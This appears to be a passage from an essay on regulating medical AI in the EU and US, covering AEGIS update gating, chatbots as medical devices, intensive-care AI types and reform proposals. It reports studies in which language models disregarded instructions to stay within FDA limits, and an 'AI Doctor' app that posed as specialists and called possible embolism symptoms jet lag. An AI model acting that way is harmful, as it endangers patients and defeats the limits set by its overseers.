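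The group's emphasis has changed since 2021. Gilbert and colleagues presented limits set in advance as the way to make learning systems possible, whereas the 2026 Comment treats those limits as the remaining obstacle. The Comment is right that a plan can't cover a change nobody foresaw, but this doesn't establish that regulators should allow such changes without a new assessment. The only procedure it suggests for open-ended learning is for developers to test adaptive algorithms in regulatory sandboxes.

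By contrast, China's 2022 guidelines require developers to lock self-learning algorithms once they are on the market, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines prohibit automatic updates unless the developer applies again and the regulator approves the modification.

There are good reasons to lock a model. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed device is easier to trace and oversee. If all 40 hospitals use the same version, a study in one provides some evidence about the others, and investigators can establish which version a patient's doctor relied on. Local learning can also go wrong in ways that are hard to detect. If staff treat a patient early because of a warning and sepsis never develops, the warning may look like a false alarm in the record, and the model may learn not to warn staff about similar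 patients.

But locking the model prevents quick repairs as well as harmful changes. For the sepsis tool, the strongest case is for a compromise in which the company retrains the model at intervals, tests it against fixed limits and gives every hospital the same approved version.

### How AEGIS decides on an update

AEGIS turns this kind of controlled retraining into rules that software can apply. It divides patient data into three sets: a training set that grows with each round, a fixed test set that is never used for training, and the newest batch of data. The newest batch is first used to check for drift, then added to the training set after expert review.

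AEGIS then approves the new version, approves it conditionally with closer monitoring, sends it for clinical review by people, or rejects it. A separate alarm applies to the version already in use, so the new version can pass while the old one sets off the alarm. That is a reason to replace the old version quickly.

Afdideh and colleagues first tested AEGIS on a sepsis model with public data from 20,336 patients. The initial version had a sensitivity of 72.3% on the fixed test set. AEGIS was to reject any version below 65% and normally send a version to clinical review if it fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the initial result. Five updates with data from the same hospital all passed. The researchers then constructed five more cases:

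| Constructed case | Sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval |
| Second-hospital data mixed into the training set | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 100 severely distorted records | 69.7% | Approval, with an alarm for the old version |
| Clean data | 82.4% | Approval |
| 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Rejection, with an alarm for the old version |

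AEGIS made the intended decision each time. This confirms that the software follows its rules, but the researchers had designed the cases to produce those outcomes. Two of the approvals also raise doubts about the rules. The rules relax the comparison with the initial model when the alarm goes off, so the version with 69.7% sensitivity passed even though a slightly better one had gone to clinical review. The version trained after the clean batch wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% at the start, but it passed because the minimum specificity was only 60%. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative, but a real plan with such a low minimum could leave nurses with twice as many false alarms.

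A second analysis used real differences between two hospitals. At the preset threshold, AEGIS detected none of the shifts in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500, with no false alarms. A small hospital could take a long time to collect data on 500 suitable patients. The drift score also measures only changes in the input data, so it would not directly detect a change in what the same readings mean, for example if giving antibiotics earlier changed which patients develop sepsis.

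The other test concerned software that outlines brain tumours on scans, with data from 2,601 people. Each version was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its outlines matched the reference outlines. AEGIS approved five of 12 updates. It rejected the last five because they scored lower on the fixed test set than the last approved version, which had scored 0.742, even though all five were above the safety floor of 0.676. One of the rejected versions scored 0.931 on the newest cases but 0.707 on the fixed set. A fixed test set helps prevent updates that work less well for the kinds of patients it contains, but it can also lead to the rejection of a model that is adapting to new ones.

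Both tests were retrospective, and no hospital used AEGIS to manage a device in patient care. The sepsis data covered each patient's entire stay in intensive care, so the model was not truly predicting sepsis in advance. Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as an internal aid for manufacturers and say it can't replace a conformity assessment. AEGIS also relies on expert-checked diagnoses and fairly large batches of data, so it suits periodic retraining much better than nightly learning in 40 hospitals.

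The brain-tumour results also show that approval can depend on one number in a plan. If AEGIS had allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019 from the last approved version, it would have approved all five final updates. Before agreeing to such a plan, a notified body would have to decide whether that tolerance was safe for patients.

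## General-purpose models and AI agents in medicine

A notified body can set an accuracy limit for the sepsis tool because the tool performs only one task. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks, and its users choose which. A nurse could paste a patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results into a chatbot and ask whether the patient might have sepsis. The answer could resemble the sepsis tool's warning, even though the chatbot's maker never declared sepsis prediction as a purpose and no notified body examined the chatbot for that use.

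Device law has limited reach over general-purpose models used in medicine because it starts from what the maker intends. The British device regulator, the MHRA, applied this principle to chatbots in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It said that a model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims, but probably is one if the developer builds or adapts it for medicine or advertises it for a medical use.

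A disclaimer doesn't stop a model from giving medical advice. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits for software that is not a device. Both still readily gave device-like decision support across a range of scenarios. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but many users want the medical answer. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, a 2026 article mainly about privacy, reports that 72% of physicians said they used AI in practice that year, much of it on consumer tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no CE mark as medical devices.

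### What the model's supplier and the device maker must do

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to document how they trained and tested each model and to give authorities this documentation on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 also requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

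None of these duties requires the supplier to show that the model answers medical questions safely. Whoever turns the model into a medical product must show this. A company that builds a sepsis assistant on another firm's model has the same duties as the sepsis tool's maker. It must prove that the finished product works, even though it did not choose the model's training data and the supplier may replace the model with a newer version. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

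The supplier of the nurse's chatbot has duties for the model, but neither set of duties requires any company to show that the chatbot's answer about sepsis is reliable.

### The group's case for device approval

Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in June 2023 that chatbots need approval as medical devices. In the announcement for a discussion named after the paper that autumn, DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), they explained that a language model becomes a device when it enters medical decision-making. According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), they also argued that almost every medical use required regulatory control in the EU and the United States, because chatbots stated falsehoods convincingly and the quality and consistency of their answers were uncertain.

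The paper also described how a developer might get such a product approved. According to the summary of its principles in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025), the product needs a clear purpose, stated limits and guardrails that keep its output within them. Developers should test it against specific benchmarks, possibly in clinical trials, and a health professional should make the final decision. These principles would turn a general chatbot back into a product with a defined purpose, which device law can handle. Models have improved since the 2023 verdict on accuracy, so that verdict is dated, but the legal argument still holds because an accurate diagnostic product is still a device.

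In September 2024, Freyer, Wiest and colleagues warned in *A future role for health applications of large language models*, a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that regulators might hesitate to enforce the rules in a market dominated by large technology companies until harm to laypeople forced them to. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of large language models in medicine*, the researchers saw some legal ambiguity but considered it clear that an app giving laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a device under both EU and US law.

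Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert documented such a case in January 2025. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads, offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4 and posed as various specialists. Users spent credits to ask it questions. The researchers tested it with three invented cases, and two physicians judged the answers. In one case, a user reported chest pain that got worse on the stairs, and the app suggested an appointment with a cardiologist instead of immediate care. In another, a user described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, without mentioning pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

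The three conversations with the app show that a popular product with an obvious medical purpose could stay on sale without approval. They are too few to estimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice, and the researchers call the app an extreme example. In November 2024, the researchers searched app stores and the web and selected 16 health applications based on language models, none of which had approval as a medical device.

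In December 2025 the group went further and argued, in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025), that regulators should treat language models that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices. Classification would then depend more on what the software does and less on what its maker claims. This would close the loophole that disclaimers create, but a test based on function would be harder to apply because the same chatbot can console a grieving user and then draft a tax letter.

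### The first approvals and the case for lighter rules

In February 2025 Gilbert told VDE (2025), a German technology association, that he knew of no approved device based on a language model. Two months later VDE (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, a tool that supports clinicians' decisions, in Class IIb, and that VDE's health experts had worked with the company on the certification. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the tool uses a GPT-4 model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature, so its purpose is much narrower than that of the underlying chatbot.

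In the March 2026 intensive-care paper, Freyer and colleagues counted two approved devices based on language models as of May 2025, Prof. Valmed in the EU and a mental-health assistant in the UK. They found none in the United States. The number has probably grown, but a current total is hard to establish because EUDAMED does not yet identify AI devices as a category. Tandem Health's *Tandem's Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* (2026) announced a coding assistant in February that would bring the total to at least three if it uses a language model.

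Some clinicians doubt that tools like Prof. Valmed should need certification. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, from August 2026, leaves open whether certified products are needed for finding information. Testing, documentation and monitoring are a heavy burden for small companies, and a neurologist can look up the same guidelines with an uncertified search engine. Costly certification could also push doctors towards consumer chatbots, which have had no medical assessment.

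Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed refining the criteria so that more AI tools count as non-devices, as some decision-support software already does in the United States. But Freyer and colleagues point out that intensive-care tools often fail the American criteria because they give a specific diagnosis or support a time-critical decision. So the sepsis tool would probably remain a device even under the American approach.

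The argument for lighter rules is strongest when the user is a professional with the time and knowledge to check the source, and weak when the user is a layperson with chest pain. It also gets weaker as the software does more of the reasoning, because a fluent summary can leave out a warning that the doctor would have seen in the guideline.

Approval guarantees less than patients may assume. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. These American figures don't measure what European notified bodies accept, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence along with the certificate.

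### Five types of system in intensive care

Freyer and colleagues classify intensive-care AI by scope (how many kinds of task a system performs) and scale (whether it deals with one patient, several patients, or a whole unit and its devices).

| Type | Example | Likely EU class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow task, one patient | Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure | IIa–IIb |
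| 2. Narrow task, several patients | CLEWICU, which predicts which patients will become unstable | IIa–IIb |
| 3. Broad tasks, one patient | Glass Health, a diagnostic assistant available without device approval | IIa–III |
| 4. Broad tasks, several patients | Research systems that allocate resources and plan logistics | IIa–III |
| 5. Coordination of many subsystems | "Hybrid AI", a research concept | Cannot be determined |

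Freyer and colleagues found the existing devices through a web search and added others from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues of FDA-authorised decision support in critical care. They then checked the products against the FDA's database, EUDAMED and the makers' websites. The table has 26 entries, fewer than the 36 in the group's April 2026 count. They call the search exploratory and acknowledge that it may have missed software that US law exempts, so the list can illustrate the types of device but is not adequate for measuring the market.

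Types 1 to 4 can still go through device approval because each is a single application with an identifiable maker and boundary. A notified body can ask what the application is for and test whether it does that. Types 3 and 4 are much harder to test because a generative model can give different answers to the same question and can produce plausible but false statements.

The paper's glossary describes broad AI as not limited to one clear intended purpose, yet its table gives both broad types a clear intended purpose. Its example of type 3 is an assistant that reads a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes and suggests diagnoses, but only within a defined indication such as suspected sepsis. This suggests a way to reconcile the two descriptions, since the broad types fit device law to the extent that their makers narrow their intended use.

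A type 5 system might read the bedside monitors, start the sepsis tool when a patient's blood pressure falls, alert the team, request a scan and write the note. Some of its parts are medical devices and others, such as a program that drafts discharge letters, may not be. The system can also change which parts it uses and in what order. Article 22 of the MDR covers packages that combine devices with other products, but Freyer and colleagues argue that it assumes the combination stays fixed. They expect much of the regulation of these systems to fall under the AI Act, which was not written for clinical safety.

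Their reasons show that a notified body would struggle to assess a type 5 system, but are less convincing on the claim that the law gives such a system no risk class. The coordinator would be software with a medical purpose if a company sold it for diagnosis or treatment, and the rule that the strictest class applies would point to a high one. The notified body would then have to assess a product whose behaviour depends on parts that other companies make and update.

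### Who is responsible when the parts interact

The sepsis tool could issue a correct warning that the nurse sees two hours late because the coordinator ranked it below a ventilator alarm, even if every part worked as its maker specified.

Freyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of liability. Under product liability, manufacturers are liable for the products they sell. Under fault-based liability, a clinician, hospital or manufacturer is liable for injuring a patient by breaching a duty of care, and courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable. The hospital is responsible for how it configures the system, who oversees the system and how the hospital monitors the results.

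A hospital or company that rebrands a high-risk system, changes its purpose or significantly modifies it can become the provider under the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that connects the sepsis tool to its own coordinator might therefore unintentionally take on a manufacturer's duties. After the late warning, investigators would have to reconstruct what each part did before anyone could assign blame.

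### Reforms the group proposes

In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) set out options for the near, medium and long term. For the near term they suggest wider enforcement discretion, in which the regulator accepts that a product is a device but chooses not to enforce some requirements. This could get low-risk tools to users faster. In the intensive-care paper, Freyer and colleagues add that regulators would have to watch the market closely to make sure such tools are low-risk.

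That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot because its risk depends on what the user asks. The "AI Doctor" might explain a blood pressure reading harmlessly and then mistake a possible embolism for jet lag. The group's 2024 call for enforcement and its 2025 call for discretion are compatible only if regulators can distinguish the two kinds of product.

For the medium term, the group favours voluntary alternative pathways. A developer could choose a review route designed for its kind of system. The regulator would then rely less on a single decision before sale and more on performance data from real use, and could move the product back to the ordinary route in cases of misconduct. TU Dresden reports that the researchers consider these pathways, together with other adaptive ones, the most effective and realistic way to bring agents into care. The approach suits software whose behaviour nobody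 can fully test in advance, but patients would use it while the evidence was still being collected. It would also work only if regulators had enough staff to review the data and were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depended on.

Regulatory sandboxes are further along. In a sandbox, a developer tries a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and with some rules relaxed. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to set up at least one AI sandbox. Britain runs one for medical AI called the AI Airlock. In *Letter to the Editor on "From Concept to Clinic"* (2025), Mathias, Schönfelder and colleagues want sandboxes to study whole hospital workflows as well as single devices. They point to alarm systems from different makers that don't work together and exhaust hospital staff. A sandbox could reveal such a problem before a hospital buys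 the equipment. Gilbert returned to the subject in 2026 with an *npj Digital Medicine* article whose title describes an international race for sandboxes and voluntary pathways.

But sandboxes don't scale, as the group itself says, because each one takes a lot of a regulator's time. A successful trial of an agent in one hospital would not authorise its use in another.

For coordinating systems, Freyer and colleagues propose approving the subsystems separately. The sepsis tool would keep its own certificate under the MDR, and common technical standards would let it exchange data with the other parts. This preserves the strengths of device law, but parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so someone still has to retest the combination whenever a part changes. The researchers also raise the possibility of "agentic oversight", in which a second AI system supervises the coordinator.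 They want its failures to be traceable and a human to be able to override it. A supervisor built on a model similar to the coordinator's might well miss the same errors.

The long-term idea is to regulate agents somewhat as countries regulate doctors. An agent would start with little autonomy and gain more only after showing that it works safely. The intensive-care paper describes tests on existing data, followed by simulation, supervised use, and then gradual increases in autonomy. A sepsis agent, for example, might first suggest blood tests, then order them with a nurse's approval, and later order them alone.

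The comparison with trainees is limited because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the agent's record may then be a poor guide to the new version. The FDA (2026) opened a consultation on generative-AI devices in August, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. By November the consultation had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

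### What the MDR reform proposal takes up

Of these ideas, the MDR reform proposal mainly adopts sandboxes, in a new Article 59c. It also includes change plans for updates. In the November 2026 Comment, Freyer and colleagues welcome the sandboxes but find them poorly connected to the rest of the law. The proposal does not specify how they would fit with the sandboxes in the AI Act or in the draft EU laws on medicines and biotechnology. The new definition of clinical data also does not cover evidence from a sandbox, so a company could complete a supervised trial and still have trouble using the results for its CE mark.

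Like a voluntary alternative pathway, the breakthrough pathway offers early advice and review in stages, but it leads to the ordinary conformity assessment. None of the changes that the Comment describes would introduce enforcement discretion or staged autonomy. The authors describe broad and agentic systems as "not addressed".

The group asks the Commission and the MDCG to clarify who is responsible for these systems and where their conformity assessment begins and ends. This is a modest request, given that the group wrote in 2025 that agents would probably stay out of care in the medium term without substantial reform. Guidance could specify which parts of a coordinating system a notified body should examine, but it could not create a new approval route or change who is liable.
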